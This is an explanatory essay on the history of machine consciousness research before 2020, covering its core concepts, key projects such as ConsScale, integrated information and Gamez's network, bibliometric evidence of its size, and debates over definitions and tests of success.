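# Why machine consciousness research stayed marginal before 2020

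## What machine consciousness research was

Machine consciousness, also called artificial consciousness, is the research programme of building systems that model, imitate or have consciousness. A small number of engineers, roboticists and philosophers took up the idea in the late 1990s, began holding workshops in 2001 and had their own journal by 2009. They borrowed from artificial intelligence (AI), psychology, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, but those larger fields took little notice of their work until about 2020. The computer scientists Reggia, Katz and Davis write in *Artificial Conscious Intelligence* that machine consciousness research developed largely outside mainstream AI, with separate goals and criteria for success and minimal exchange of ideas between the two.

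*Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008), a survey by a computer scientist who worked on one of the field's robots, describes a mixed network of researchers with no clearly defined common goals. Some wanted better robots, others wanted to test theories about the brain, and a few hoped to build something that could feel.

### Feeling and function

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it feels like to be in a state. Thomas Nagel gave the usual formulation in his 1974 essay *What is it like to be a bat?*, writing that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, writing in Scientific American, gives the examples of the pain of an infected tooth, the taste of Nutella and the slow passage of time when one is bored.

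Functional consciousness is the information processing that goes with being conscious, such as attention, report and planning, described without reference to feeling. For example, someone with a toothache can hardly attend to anything else, can say which tooth it is, chews on the other side and calls the dentist. An engineer could write a specification for all of this. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) traces the distinction between functional and phenomenal consciousness, or feeling itself, to the philosopher Ned Block. In 1995, Block separated phenomenal consciousness from "access" consciousness, which is narrower than functional consciousness and covers the availability of information for reasoning, report and decision.

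The hard problem is explaining why any physical or computational process is accompanied by experience. A dentist can follow the signal from the nerve to the brain and explain why the patient winces and complains, without explaining why the patient feels pain. The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the problem, contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, focuses attention and reports its own states. These are easy only by comparison, in that scientists have some idea what an answer would look like. Philosophers illustrate the gap with the zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experience.

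Weak artificial consciousness simulates consciousness or its functions, while strong artificial consciousness aims at machines that really have experience. A dental school's mannequin that flinches and cries out when a student's drill slips, but feels nothing, is a very crude example of the weak kind. If the drill actually hurt the mannequin, it would be an example of the strong kind. The terms follow the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 distinguished weak AI, which uses the computer as a tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, according to which a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Searle rejected the strong view with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese receives Chinese characters, follows rules for manipulating them and hands out sensible replies without understanding a word.

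Elamrani points out that a system would be hard to classify this way if it performed, at the human level, every function that goes with consciousness in humans. It would be strong if those functions are enough for experience, and weak if experience also needs something else, such as living tissue. Its builders could know everything about its design and still not know which kind they had made.

### Four aims

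Most researchers did not work on "consciousness" as a whole, and Gamez sorted what they did into four areas, MC1 to MC4.

- MC1 covers machines with the external behaviour that goes with consciousness. People can walk, or drive home from work, with their minds elsewhere, but they seem to need consciousness to hold a conversation or to learn many new behaviours. Success would mean a machine that did such things as an awake person does them, by any method at all, even an enormous lookup table.
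- MC2 covers the cognitive characteristics of consciousness, among them imagination, emotion and a sense of self. Success would mean a system with working counterparts of these inside it, whether or not an onlooker could see any difference in what it did.
- MC3 covers architectures that some theory names as a cause or correlate of human consciousness. Success would mean a model that behaved as the theory predicts and matched what experimenters find in people.
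- MC4 covers phenomenally conscious machines. Success would mean that there was something it was like to be the machine.

Gamez calls the first three relatively uncontroversial, since researchers can pursue them without claiming that a machine feels anything. They correspond roughly to weak artificial consciousness, and MC4 to strong. He notes that a simulation of fear need not contain fear, just as a program can model the price of gold without any gold in the computer. Conversely, a device grown from biological neurons might have experiences without the architecture of human consciousness or any of the behaviour associated with it, and Chalmers has suggested that even thermostats may have simple conscious states.

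Single projects often spanned several areas. Gamez placed a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors in the first three. Its designer, Stan Franklin, thought the program was unlikely to have real experience but did not rule it out entirely. The distinction between MC1 and MC4 may not last either. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that once robots could reproduce most human behaviour, we would have to credit them with experience, because behaviour is our only guide to anyone else's experience.

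Gamez devised this scheme himself to organize the field, and he included some people who did not think of themselves as working on machine consciousness. It is still useful for judging why the field stayed small, because objections that seem to rule out the whole field often apply to only part of it. Searle's argument applies only to MC4, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claims about what computers cannot do apply mainly to MC1. A researcher who modelled attention could accept that the hard problem was insoluble and keep working.

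### The workspace and the internal model

Two design ideas recur in the systems these researchers built. The first, the global workspace, came from psychology, where Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988. *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (Aleksander, 2007) describes how it works. Many unconscious processes, some for perception and others for memory, run in parallel and compete to place their output in a shared workspace. Current sensory input helps determine which output matters most. The workspace then broadcasts the winning output to every process, and each process changes its next state accordingly. For Baars, that broadcast is the conscious event.

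For example, a woman reading in a noisy café hears her own name. Until then her brain had processed the chatter without her noticing. The name wins the competition, and within a moment she has looked up from the page, is trying to remember whose voice it was and is getting ready to answer. In this way the theory explains why conscious thoughts come one after another although much else in the brain happens in parallel. It also explains how people cope with novelty, since a problem that no single process can solve goes out to all of them. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues built a version from simulated neurons and gave it the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In Gamez's summary, the specialised processes handled the easy cases alone, and only the conflicting ones needed sustained activity in the workspace.

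Roboticists tended to prefer the internal model, a system's representation of its own body and surroundings that it uses to try out actions before taking them. People use one when they imagine how to turn a sofa before carrying it up a staircase. A robot with an internal model simulates itself in its environment and corrects the simulation using its sensors. Before moving, it tries possible actions in the simulation and picks the one with the best result. In some designs, the robot also compares the camera image it expected after moving with the one it got, and uses the difference to repair the model.

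In *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, their abstract for the 2001 workshop, Rodney Goodman and Owen Holland supposed that a robot in a demanding enough environment would split its model into two parts, one for the world and one for itself. They speculated that the self model would be a conscious entity. They did not claim that the simple simulated robot they later experimented with was conscious. Aleksander describes a rival school, the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, which holds that an organism has little need of internal representations because it can consult the world itself.

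Both designs are proposals about functional consciousness. An engineer can check that a workspace broadcasts or that a robot plans with its model, but this doesn't show whether either system feels anything. Franklin acknowledged this in the title of a 2001 talk, where he said his group had a "conscious" software agent running and added, "How conscious is it? I don't know."

### Why anyone tried

Researchers gave two reasons for the work: to understand human consciousness by building it, and to build more capable machines. Elamrani finds both throughout the field's history. Both also appear in Conscious Robots' *International Journal of Machine Consciousness (IJMC)* (2008), which announces the new journal and lists the study of consciousness alongside human-like robots and more efficient control systems.

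The scientific case for machine consciousness research was that building a theory of consciousness as a working model makes the theory explicit and testable. Gamez hoped that models of brain architecture would help doctors diagnose patients who are in a coma, or who have locked-in syndrome and are awake but cannot move or speak. He thought even the search for feeling in machines might be useful, if it produced methods for testing whether an animal such as a snail feels pain.

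The engineering argument started from complexity. Ricardo Sanz, who worked on control systems in Madrid, held that machines expected to behave correctly in a complicated world must rely more and more on adaptation and learning. He suspected that a controller able to model and reflect on itself might have something in common with a conscious being. Gamez expected machines with imagination and emotion to understand human language and the human world in a more human way, and therefore to be much more useful.

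These were forecasts by people who wanted the work to continue, and Gamez conceded that the benefits were only starting to appear. The two motives also implied different standards. A model of the brain succeeds if it behaves like a brain, mistakes included, while a controller has to work better than the alternatives. The field therefore had to satisfy both neuroscientists and engineers.

### From the 2001 workshop to the renamed journal

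The usual starting date for the field is May 2001, when the Swartz Foundation, a private sponsor of brain research, paid for a workshop at the Banbury Center of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. About twenty people came. The foundation's programme, *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), includes talks by Baars, Block, Chalmers, Dehaene and Koch, who were already well known. According to the *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to the papers that followed, Koch ended the meeting by asking who would now answer yes to the question in its title, and all but one person raised a hand.

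The field kept quoting a sentence from Koch's closing remarks. In *Systems with ‘subjective feelings’*, Aleksander and Morton (2019) report it as a statement that we know of "no fundamental law or principle operating in this universe" that forbids subjective feelings in artefacts designed or evolved by humans. In his earlier version, Aleksander uses the phrase "known law of nature" and reports that the whole audience agreed with the sentence, although they could not agree on a precise definition of consciousness.

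This is a modest claim, because people can know of no law against a conscious machine without knowing how to build one. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who attended, left with the impression that nobody yet knew how. In *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?*, he recalls that whatever mechanism a speaker proposed, the audience could always imagine a computer running it without being conscious. He too thought that a computer could be conscious, but added that nobody could yet test for it. The show of hands is also weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers had not asked the question at the start, so they could not tell whether the meeting had changed any minds, and the voters were people already interested enough in the subject to spend three days on it.

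Koch and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi repeated the principle in *Can machines be conscious?* (2008), with the qualification "in theory, anyway". Koch later argued, in the abstract of a talk titled *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, that conventional computers will not experience anything and that human-level consciousness would need hardware built more like a brain. The two positions are consistent because "artefacts" includes much more than computers, but much of the field's work ran on ordinary computers.

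After 2001, researchers in the field met about once a year, and by 2007 a British research council had funded a substantial robot project. The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* published its first issue in June 2009 under the roboticist Antonio Chella. Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC* lists Baars, Franklin and Aleksander among the contributors. The journal was meant to unify research then scattered over many unrelated publications and make it more visible. It lasted until 2014, and its successor, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, dates from 2020. Elamrani describes the change as a rebranding, which leaves out the gap of several years. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, announced the "reborn" journal only after the old one had ceased publication. The new title dropped "machine consciousness", which Gamez had expected to become the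 standard name for the field.

### Six explanations

Participants and outside observers have offered six explanations of why the field stayed marginal for those two decades.

- Researchers had no agreed definition of consciousness and no agreed test for it, so they could not show that one project had got further than another.
- Because of the hard problem, even a perfect imitation of a conscious being would have left open whether the machine felt anything.
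- The machines were modest, and did little that engineers could not get more cheaply by other means.
- There was little money, which kept most designs small or on paper.
- The people were few and worked far apart, in different disciplines, with too little contact to build on one another's results.
- Hype made the subject look unserious, and a taboo on consciousness among scientists kept careful people away from it.

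## How marginal the field was, and how to judge an explanation

Elamrani searched Google Scholar for "artificial consciousness" or "machine consciousness" and found 166 results for 1950 to 2009, 343 for 2010 to 2019 and 480 since 2020. The first figure averages fewer than three a year, but hardly anyone worked on the subject before the late 1990s. Even if all 166 had appeared in the 2000s, the rate would have been only about 17 a year, compared with 34 in the 2010s and between 80 and 96 since 2020, depending on when in 2025 Elamrani ran the search. Output therefore at least doubled from the 2000s to the 2010s, but in the 2010s it still averaged fewer than three publications a month worldwide.

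Elamrani describes the search only as "simple". Google Scholar can search whole texts or titles alone, and the low totals suggest that this search covered only titles. A full-text search should return everything in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, whose name contains one of the two phrases, and everything that cites it. A title search would miss most of the field's work. PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists 17 items from the journal's 2014 volume, and only two of them have either phrase in the title. The growth is easier to trust than the totals, although some of it must come from the general growth of academic publishing.

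The 2014 volume was also thin. Twelve of its 17 items were short pieces in a single issue, most of them reviews of two books, one by the engineer Pentti Haikonen and one by Aleksander and Morton, or the authors' replies. Thirteen people wrote the twelve pieces, and Conscious Robots also lists six of those people as contributors to the first issue in 2009. The December 2014 contents page of World Scientific's *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* (2014) has five articles.

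### A count by citation

A second measure comes from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, which sorts the publications in Web of Science, a large citation database, by subject. According to KTH's *Classification of Journal Articles*, software groups publications that cite one another and labels each group with its most characteristic terms. The underlying database covers journals from 1980 and conference proceedings from 1990, according to KTH's documentation. In an edition from about 2015, the group labeled "machine consciousness" has 303 publications.

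Other groups in the same edition are much larger. KTH puts 1,167 publications in a group on conscious and unconscious perception, and other parts of consciousness science, such as blindsight, binocular rivalry and the attentional blink, each have their own group. The philosophical groups are larger too, with 1,665 publications on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and 816 on the Chinese Room and the Turing test. By this measure, academics wrote nearly three times as much about whether a machine could think or understand as about machine consciousness.

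The figure of 303 is also flawed. Web of Science seems to have left out the field's own journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, which would otherwise head the list of journals typical of the group but does not appear there. An online encyclopedia's entry for the journal mentions indexing only in Scopus, a rival database. The group also includes a good deal of work that never used the field's name. Only 12 of the 303 publications have "machine consciousness" among their keywords, and only 7 have "artificial consciousness". KTH's percentages imply that about 31 publications in the whole classification carried the first keyword and about 15 the second. More than half of these fell outside the group because their citation links were mainly to papers in other subjects. The field's journal was founded to remedy this scattering.

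The group's closest neighbours are imitation learning and evolutionary robotics, and KTH places the group within a larger one on social robots. Unconscious perception is the fourth closest. Judging by citations, the people who built these systems were more closely connected to other roboticists than to scientists studying consciousness in the laboratory.

A third count, in Abdul Aziz's *A Literature Review and Bibliometric Analysis of Mind and Artificial Consciousness Worldwide*, is less useful. It found 509 papers from 2000 to mid-2022, with yearly output going up and down, but its search paired "artificial consciousness" with "mind consciousness" and left out "machine consciousness". Nobody seems to have published a count of the field's papers at the large AI conferences, which would be the most direct measure of how much notice AI researchers took of it.

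### Claims of momentum

People in the field often described it as growing quickly. Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance called it "a swiftly emerging field of international presence" in *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, their 2005 introduction to a symposium they had organised, and cited six meetings since 2001 as proof. Gamez wrote of a "growing number of meetings" and listed ten. Five took place from 2001 to 2003 and five from 2004 to 2008, so his list does not show them becoming more frequent.

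By 2018 the message was more mixed. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) wrote that the notion of machine consciousness had "gained momentum and attracted considerable interest" in recent years, but they also described a "persistent and generalized lack of results" on real experience. By then Chella's journal had not published an issue for more than three years.

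These statements are compatible with the counts. A field that goes from 17 papers a year to 34 has doubled, which can feel like a great deal of activity to someone inside it who knows most of the authors, but someone outside could easily not notice. A good explanation therefore has to show why a field that was growing from almost nothing stayed so small for two decades, and why larger fields paid it so little attention. An explanation that implies the field was shrinking, or that nobody could work in it at all, does not fit the counts.

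### Who belongs in the count

Any count depends on who belongs to the field, and its members defined it differently. Jeffrey Krichmar and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman built a series of robots called Darwin, whose simulated nervous systems followed a brain architecture that Edelman and others associated with consciousness. Gamez left the robots out of his survey because Krichmar and Edelman did not explicitly link them to consciousness. But he included Dehaene's simulations of the global workspace, although Dehaene presented them as neuroscience rather than machine consciousness.

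That is a reasonable rule, since Dehaene did at least say that his models were about consciousness. It is harder to see why the rule would include Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks and colleagues built in the 1990s. They did not present it as machine consciousness either. Gamez included it partly because the philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that Cog might come to have experiences. If someone else's argument is enough, there is a case for including the Darwin robots too. To argue that neuroscientists take the subject seriously, Manzotti and Chella point to Edelman's use of robots to test parts of his theory of consciousness. KTH's software, which has no information about anyone's intentions, also puts several of Edelman's characteristic terms in the machine consciousness group.

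The field can be defined much more broadly. Gamez's first aim, MC1, covers any attempt to pass the Turing test, including entries in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition. It also covers research on artificial general intelligence, which attempts to reproduce human intelligence as a whole. Elamrani lists fourteen features that researchers have looked for in tests of artificial consciousness, such as attention, imagination and language, and observes that AI developers have already built most of them to some extent, with the exception of qualia. If building those features counts as machine consciousness research, the field was never marginal, because much ambitious AI research belonged to it without using the name.

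The explicit programme, meaning the work of people who said they were trying to model or build consciousness, stayed marginal. The 303 publications in KTH's group are more than six times the roughly 46 uses of the two keywords, but both figures are small. The choice of boundary affects the explanations as well as the total. Someone who leaves out Cog and Dehaene will find a poorer field with less impressive machines than someone who includes them. If some researchers kept the word "consciousness" out of their papers to protect themselves, a search for the word would miss the people who best illustrate the taboo. It is fairest to keep the boundary at the explicit programme and treat work just outside it as a comparison.

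### What kind of evidence there is

No historian or sociologist seems to have written a dedicated study of the field. Elamrani covers its early history in a few paragraphs of a general overview. Chrisley and colleagues declined to give a scholarly account of earlier approaches and said there was no clear consensus on what the first generation had been. Abdul Aziz, writing two decades after the Banbury workshop, presents his study as the first bibliometric analysis of the subject. Gamez's survey covers systems and theories thoroughly but does not trace who got grants or posts.

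The remaining evidence is mostly testimony, nearly all from participants. They are reliable on what they built, where they met and what they believed at the time, but less so on why other people stayed away. A student who chose a different thesis topic, or a reviewer who turned down a grant application, probably left no public record of the decision, and the people who wrote about the field were mostly those who had stayed.

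Participants also had interests that could bias their accounts. An organiser wants people to come to the next symposium, and an engineer whose robots have disappointed may prefer to blame a philosophical obstacle. Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. Chella had reason to emphasise progress in robot consciousness, so his admission that there had been little is better evidence than his remark about momentum. His diagnosis of the cause deserves less weight, because he and Manzotti were offering a new framework and their case for it depended on the old one having failed.

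### Five tests

With evidence like this, almost any of the six explanations can sound plausible. Five tests help to separate them.

The timing test is whether the handicap existed when the field was small. The journal's closure in 2014, for example, cannot explain why so few people worked on the subject in 2005. Conditions that held throughout the period pass this test easily, so passing it is only weak evidence for them. They may help explain the low output, but they cannot explain why output doubled.

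We can test an explanation by checking whether other fields with the same handicap also stayed small. If they grew, the handicap was not enough by itself. Manzotti and Chella argue this way when they note that researchers never agreed on a definition of intelligence and carried on with AI regardless. Comparison can also reveal a cause unrelated to consciousness. In a later edition, KTH has a group on machine ethics with 283 publications, about as many as machine consciousness had, although nobody working on machine ethics had to explain how a machine could feel. Perhaps new subjects at the edge of AI were usually small in those years. Because no two fields differ in only one respect, a comparison can weaken an explanation more easily than it can prove one.

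An explanation needs evidence of its mechanism, meaning the steps by which the handicap kept the field small. Manzotti and Chella blame the hard problem for the lack of progress. They argue that researchers who accepted it felt entitled to work on easier questions and leave experience alone. They quote the neuroscientist Anil Seth recommending that scientists study the properties of consciousness without worrying too much about why it exists. The quotation documents one step, since it shows a leading researcher deliberately setting the problem aside. Showing that this kept the field small would take further evidence, such as a rejected proposal, a funder's stated policy, or a researcher who says they left for this reason.

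The test of direction is whether the supposed cause is really an effect, or just the same fact in other words. Having few people and little money is part of what it means for a field to be marginal, so citing these shortages explains nothing without showing what kept the people and money away. Causes can also be circular. A field with no impressive results attracts little money, and so lacks the means to produce any. In such cases it matters which shortage came first, and whether outside help ever broke the circle.

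The removal test is to check what happened to the field when a handicap went away. The sharp rise in output after 2019 makes this test possible. A handicap that was still fully in place while the field grew cannot have been enough on its own to keep it small. If a handicap eased as the field grew, concluding that it had kept the field small is riskier, because AI was changing fast in the same years and several handicaps may have eased together.

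An explanation can fail one of these tests and still be partly right. For example, disagreement over definitions might do a lot of harm to a poorly funded field but little to a well-funded one. Looking at the well-funded field would then make the disagreement seem harmless. The tests are therefore better at showing that a handicap was not enough on its own to keep a field marginal than at showing that it had no effect.

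## No agreed definition and no agreed test of success

A field builds up results when one group can show that it has got further than another and the next group can start from there. Machine consciousness researchers' own complaints suggest that they could not do this. In his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) repeats the remark from his survey that the field had no clearly defined goals. He opens the thesis with a passage from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who says that consciousness researchers had no standard theory to criticise and no list of the things a theory should explain.

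Without an agreed list of what consciousness requires, nobody could rank two successful projects. One group might have a robot that planned its movements with an internal model, and another a program that broadcast information through a global workspace. Each system would do what its designers thought consciousness required, but neither would impress someone who thought it required something else.

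In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued that there was no single thing called consciousness to define. He gave the example of a sleepwalker who opens a door and goes downstairs. Most people agree that someone who is asleep is unconscious. They also agree that the sleepwalker must have seen the handle and the steps, and that anyone who sees things is conscious. These judgments together imply that the sleepwalker is both conscious and unconscious. Sloman thought technical terms did not help, because writers used "phenomenal consciousness" and "access consciousness" in different ways while assuming that the meaning was clear.

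Sloman thought this was why debates about consciousness never ended. In engineering, he said, a typical researcher picked a definition, often on the authority of a famous philosopher or psychologist, and built something to match. Some critics then dismissed the result because they denied that the phenomenon existed even in humans. Others held that only a product of evolution could be conscious, which ruled out every machine in advance, and the rest preferred their own definitions. Metzinger's theory includes a version of the evolutionary objection. One of its eleven constraints on conscious experience is that mental contents must have come about through natural selection, so a machine that met the other ten would be conscious only in a weaker sense.

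Sloman proposed asking about particular abilities, such as introspection, instead of consciousness. Even a line of code that compares two stored numbers uses information about the program's own state, so in a trivial sense nearly all programs introspect. But a designer can specify something more interesting, such as a subsystem that monitors the rest of the program while it runs, detects a lack of progress on a problem, and records this for later use. Other engineers could then check whether a program had such a subsystem. Sloman had been arguing for this approach for three decades, so he was not a neutral source, and he described the dismissals only in general terms.

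Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, three computer scientists in Madrid, concluded instead that the field should agree on a provisional measure and improve it later. In *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness* (2009), they argued that a young field needs shared tools for comparison, to track its progress and to find the most promising lines of work. They set six requirements. The measure should apply to any machine, whatever its hardware, and to any kind of task. A current computer should be able to calculate it in a reasonable time. It should give degrees of consciousness, and it should report different abilities separately, because a single total would hide too much. It should also take account of a machine's internal workings, so that a machine with pre-programmed responses could not pass.

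No existing measure met all six criteria. The scales doctors use for coma patients work only for humans. The Turing test requires human-level performance, so it cannot distinguish between two simple robots.

### Four yardsticks

Researchers proposed many criteria for consciousness. In 2003 Aleksander and his colleague Barry Dunmall listed five "axioms", mechanisms they considered minimally necessary for consciousness. A man at breakfast illustrates all five. He sees a cup as an object out there on the table, in a definite place relative to his body (depiction). He can picture it full when it is empty (imagination). He picks it out from the things around it (attention), considers whether to make tea or coffee (planning, which Aleksander later renamed volition), and chooses coffee because the thought of it pleases him (emotion).

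To apply the axioms, an engineer looks for mechanisms that do each of these jobs. Depiction, for example, needs units that combine what the eye sees with where it is pointing. Neuroscientists had found such cells in monkeys. The cells respond to a small visual stimulus only when the animal is looking in a particular direction. Aleksander arrived at the axioms by introspection and regarded the list as preliminary. By the time Gamez wrote his thesis, he noted, Aleksander was giving depiction priority over the other four axioms. Aleksander had also designed an architecture that contained all five mechanisms, so systems built on it automatically met his standard.

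In *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2008), the Madrid group of Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis proposed its own scale, ConsScale, with thirteen levels numbered from −1 to 11. The lowest three cover things that do not interact with their surroundings enough to count as agents, such as a body whose sensors are not connected to its motors. Each of the other levels has a characteristic behaviour and, except at the top, a rough biological equivalent.

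| Level | Name | What the agent must do | Biological equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reactive | Respond by fixed reflexes | Virus |
| 3 | Rational | Let memory affect its responses | Earthworm |
| 4 | Attentional | Pick out a target and pursue or avoid it | Fish |
| 5 | Executive | Switch between several goals | Four-legged mammal |
| 6 | Emotional | Assess its own state and apply lessons generally | Monkey |
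| 7 | Self-conscious | Recognise itself in a mirror and use tools | Monkey |
| 8 | Empathic | Model others and work with them towards a shared goal | Chimpanzee |
| 9 | Social | Lie and scheme | Child of four |
| 10 | Human-like | Pass the Turing test and help create a culture | Adult human |
| 11 | Super-conscious | Coordinate several streams of consciousness | None |

An agent reaches a level of ConsScale only if it also passes all the levels below. Arrabales and colleagues put most existing agents at levels 2 to 4, and they could not think of a conclusive test for level 11. The scale gave researchers a definite target, but the order of its levels was open to dispute. A robot that recognised itself in a mirror but could not switch between goals would get no credit for recognising itself, and its designers might reasonably object. The following year Arrabales and colleagues acknowledged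 that ConsScale measured cognitive abilities and did not account for the phenomenal side of consciousness.

Tononi instead proposed a number called integrated information, written Φ (phi), which measures how far the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The version that Gamez used takes five steps to calculate.

1. Take a group of elements, such as neurons, and divide it into two parts, A and B.
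2. Make A fire at random, so that it goes through all its possible patterns, and measure how much B's activity depends on them. The result is the effective information from A to B, EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the activity is.
3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the weakest link, where the total is lowest after an adjustment for the size of the parts. The unadjusted total at that division is the group's Φ.
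5. Repeat all of this for every possible group. The group with the highest Φ is the "main complex", which Tononi takes to be the conscious part of the system.

If the neurons in a group have no effect on one another, its Φ is zero. Φ is hard to calculate because a group of 20 neurons can be divided in two in 524,287 ways, and each extra neuron roughly doubles that number. Tononi's examples had only 10 to 20 elements. Gamez also reports a 2006 critique by Anil Seth and colleagues, who showed that even simple networks could be designed to have a Φ as high as desired. For one pair of linked oscillators, Φ depended on the units of measurement and could be infinite.

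Gamez added an ordinal scale meant to predict how conscious people will judge a machine to be, based on its physical resemblance to a human brain. A system gets a weight between 0.1 and 1 for each of several factors, including its speed, its size, what carries out its functions, how many of them run at once, and whether it is analogue or digital. The product of the weights determines its place among 192 ranks, which Gamez converted to a rating between 0 and 1. A human brain gets 1, living neurons that control a virtual animal get 0.99, and Franklin's program for the US Navy gets 0.245. Gamez admitted that the weights were subjective and somewhat arbitrary. Because the scale rates how a system is built, a person in dreamless sleep also gets 1. He intended the scale to be used alongside a theory of consciousness.

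### Twenty-one tests

By 2018 researchers had proposed many more tests for machine consciousness. Manzotti and Chella cite a review in which Elamrani, who then published as Raoult, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined 21. Some tests were based on a machine's architecture, and seemed at least to offer a way to test for qualia. Others were based on its behaviour, which is easier to observe but leaves more to the observer's interpretation. Researchers from different disciplines tested for different features, so a machine's result could depend on the tester's discipline.

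A field can work with many tests, as AI does with hundreds, unless people accept only the tests that suit their own theory. The philosopher Susan Schneider tried to avoid this problem with two tests meant to satisfy theorists of many persuasions. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, replied that both had an "audience problem": the people who most need convincing suspect that a machine has the wrong architecture for consciousness, and that suspicion should also make them doubt that passing the test proves anything. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) still found most proposed tests to be of limited use.

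### One network, three theories

Gamez's attempt to solve the problem illustrates it most clearly. He built a single neural network and worked out which parts of it would be conscious according to the theories of Tononi, Aleksander and Metzinger.

The network had 17,544 simulated neurons and 698,625 connections. It controlled a virtual robot's single eye, which could look at a red cube or a blue cube but not both. In training, the network learned which eye movements went with which colours. After training, whenever something blue came into view, a small layer of neurons named Inhibition cut the network off from its camera and its muscles. In a process Gamez called imagination, the network then tried out eye movements internally, activating the images associated with them. When one of these images was red, another small layer, named Emotion, switched Inhibition off and the eye moved.

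The network ranked near the middle of his own ordinal scale. It lost nothing for its size or the arrangement of its neurons. It received factors of 0.55 for running more slowly than a brain, 0.1 for using computer code to do the work of neurons, 0.55 for running only some of its functions at the same time, 0.1 for being digital, and 0.1 for having nothing that corresponded to molecules. Multiplied together, these factors give about 0.0003, which put the network in position 111 of 192 and gave it a rating of 0.43.

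To apply the three theories, Gamez needed a rule for each that a computer could check neuron by neuron. He then recorded the network for about 900 time steps while it looked around, imagined and looked again.

Under Tononi's theory, a firing neuron was conscious if it belonged to the main complex. Gamez used approximations to find this complex because he could not check every possible group of neurons. Even 91 neurons can be divided in two in about 10²⁷ ways. The main complex he found had 91 neurons, about half a per cent of the network, and a Φ of 103. It included all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few neurons from other layers. The only members that fired during the recording were in Inhibition and Emotion. Because none of these represented anything outside the network, the theory implied that the network was conscious but not conscious of anything.

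To apply Aleksander's theory, Gamez looked for depiction. He counted a neuron as conscious if its activity carried information about both the visual input and the position of the eye, and he took the smaller of the two amounts as the degree of consciousness. Only two layers qualified, one for red and one for blue, with 8,192 neurons between them. By this measure, the network would have experienced red and blue as part of an outside world. But it could not have consciously distinguished seeing a colour from imagining it, because the Inhibition and Emotion layers were unconscious.

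In Metzinger's minimal form of consciousness, a single, unified world is present to a system in a single "now", and the system cannot tell that this world is its own model. Gamez tested a network for this by using Φ to measure unity and treating feedback loops as a sign of the "now". He left out the last condition because he had no way to detect it, and almost the whole network met the other two.

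All three theories therefore implied that the network had some consciousness, and Gamez claimed on that basis to have created an extremely limited form of it. The theories agreed on little else. During the recording, no neuron was conscious according to both Tononi's and Aleksander's theories. Tononi's theory implied that the network normally chose and made the robot's eye movements unconsciously. Aleksander's implied that it chose them unconsciously but was conscious while making them, and Metzinger's implied that it was conscious throughout.

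Gamez also could not tell how much consciousness his network's Φ of 103 represented, because as far as he knew, nobody had measured Φ in a waking human brain. He wrote that the field urgently needed a reference standard, like the platinum bar that used to define the metre. Without one, a group that built a network with a Φ of 206 could not have shown that it was any closer to human consciousness.

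Some of the disagreement came from Gamez's own rules, because he had to turn Aleksander's and Metzinger's descriptions into formulas himself. Adding one more of Metzinger's constraints would have excluded the input and output layers. Gamez saw the conflicting predictions as an advantage, because experimenters could use them to eliminate theories once brain scanners improved and robots could report their conscious states. But in 2008 neither condition had been met, and it was unclear whether a robot's report could ever be evidence of experience.

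### What AI had instead of a definition

Manzotti and Chella answered this complaint by pointing out that AI researchers had no agreed definition of their subject either, citing a review by Legg and Hutter that found more than 70 definitions of "intelligence". Reggia, Huang and Katz made the same reply and added the example of artificial life, in which researchers simulate living things without a generally accepted definition of life. They also noted that doctors routinely decide whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, although nobody can observe another person's mind directly.

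This is a good argument against the need for a definition, but a test of success is a separate matter, and AI had many. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people who denied that it was intelligent still agreed that it had won. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network mislabelled about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Whatever they thought intelligence was, the next year's entrants knew the error rate they had to beat.

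The other two examples are less useful. Artificial life researchers could not agree on when a simulated creature would count as alive, and their field also stayed far smaller than AI. Doctors can check their judgements against what patients say after recovering, which nobody could do with a robot.

Machine consciousness researchers could have had tests like AI's for much of their work, even without agreeing on what "consciousness" meant. Three of the field's four aims, MC1 to MC3, concern behaviour, cognitive abilities and architecture, all of which an outsider can check. Gamez measured activity in the blue half of his network's visual input and found that it was much lower when the imagination circuit was on. Another group could have tried to improve on this result with the same robot and cubes.

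However, a win on such a task would have looked like a success for robotics. If a robot with imagination had outperformed one without it, the result would have shown that planning ahead is useful, which most roboticists already believed. It would not have supported the distinctive claim of machine consciousness, that abilities like this have something to do with being conscious. This is the strongest reason to think that the lack of a success test hurt machine consciousness more than the lack of a definition hurt AI.

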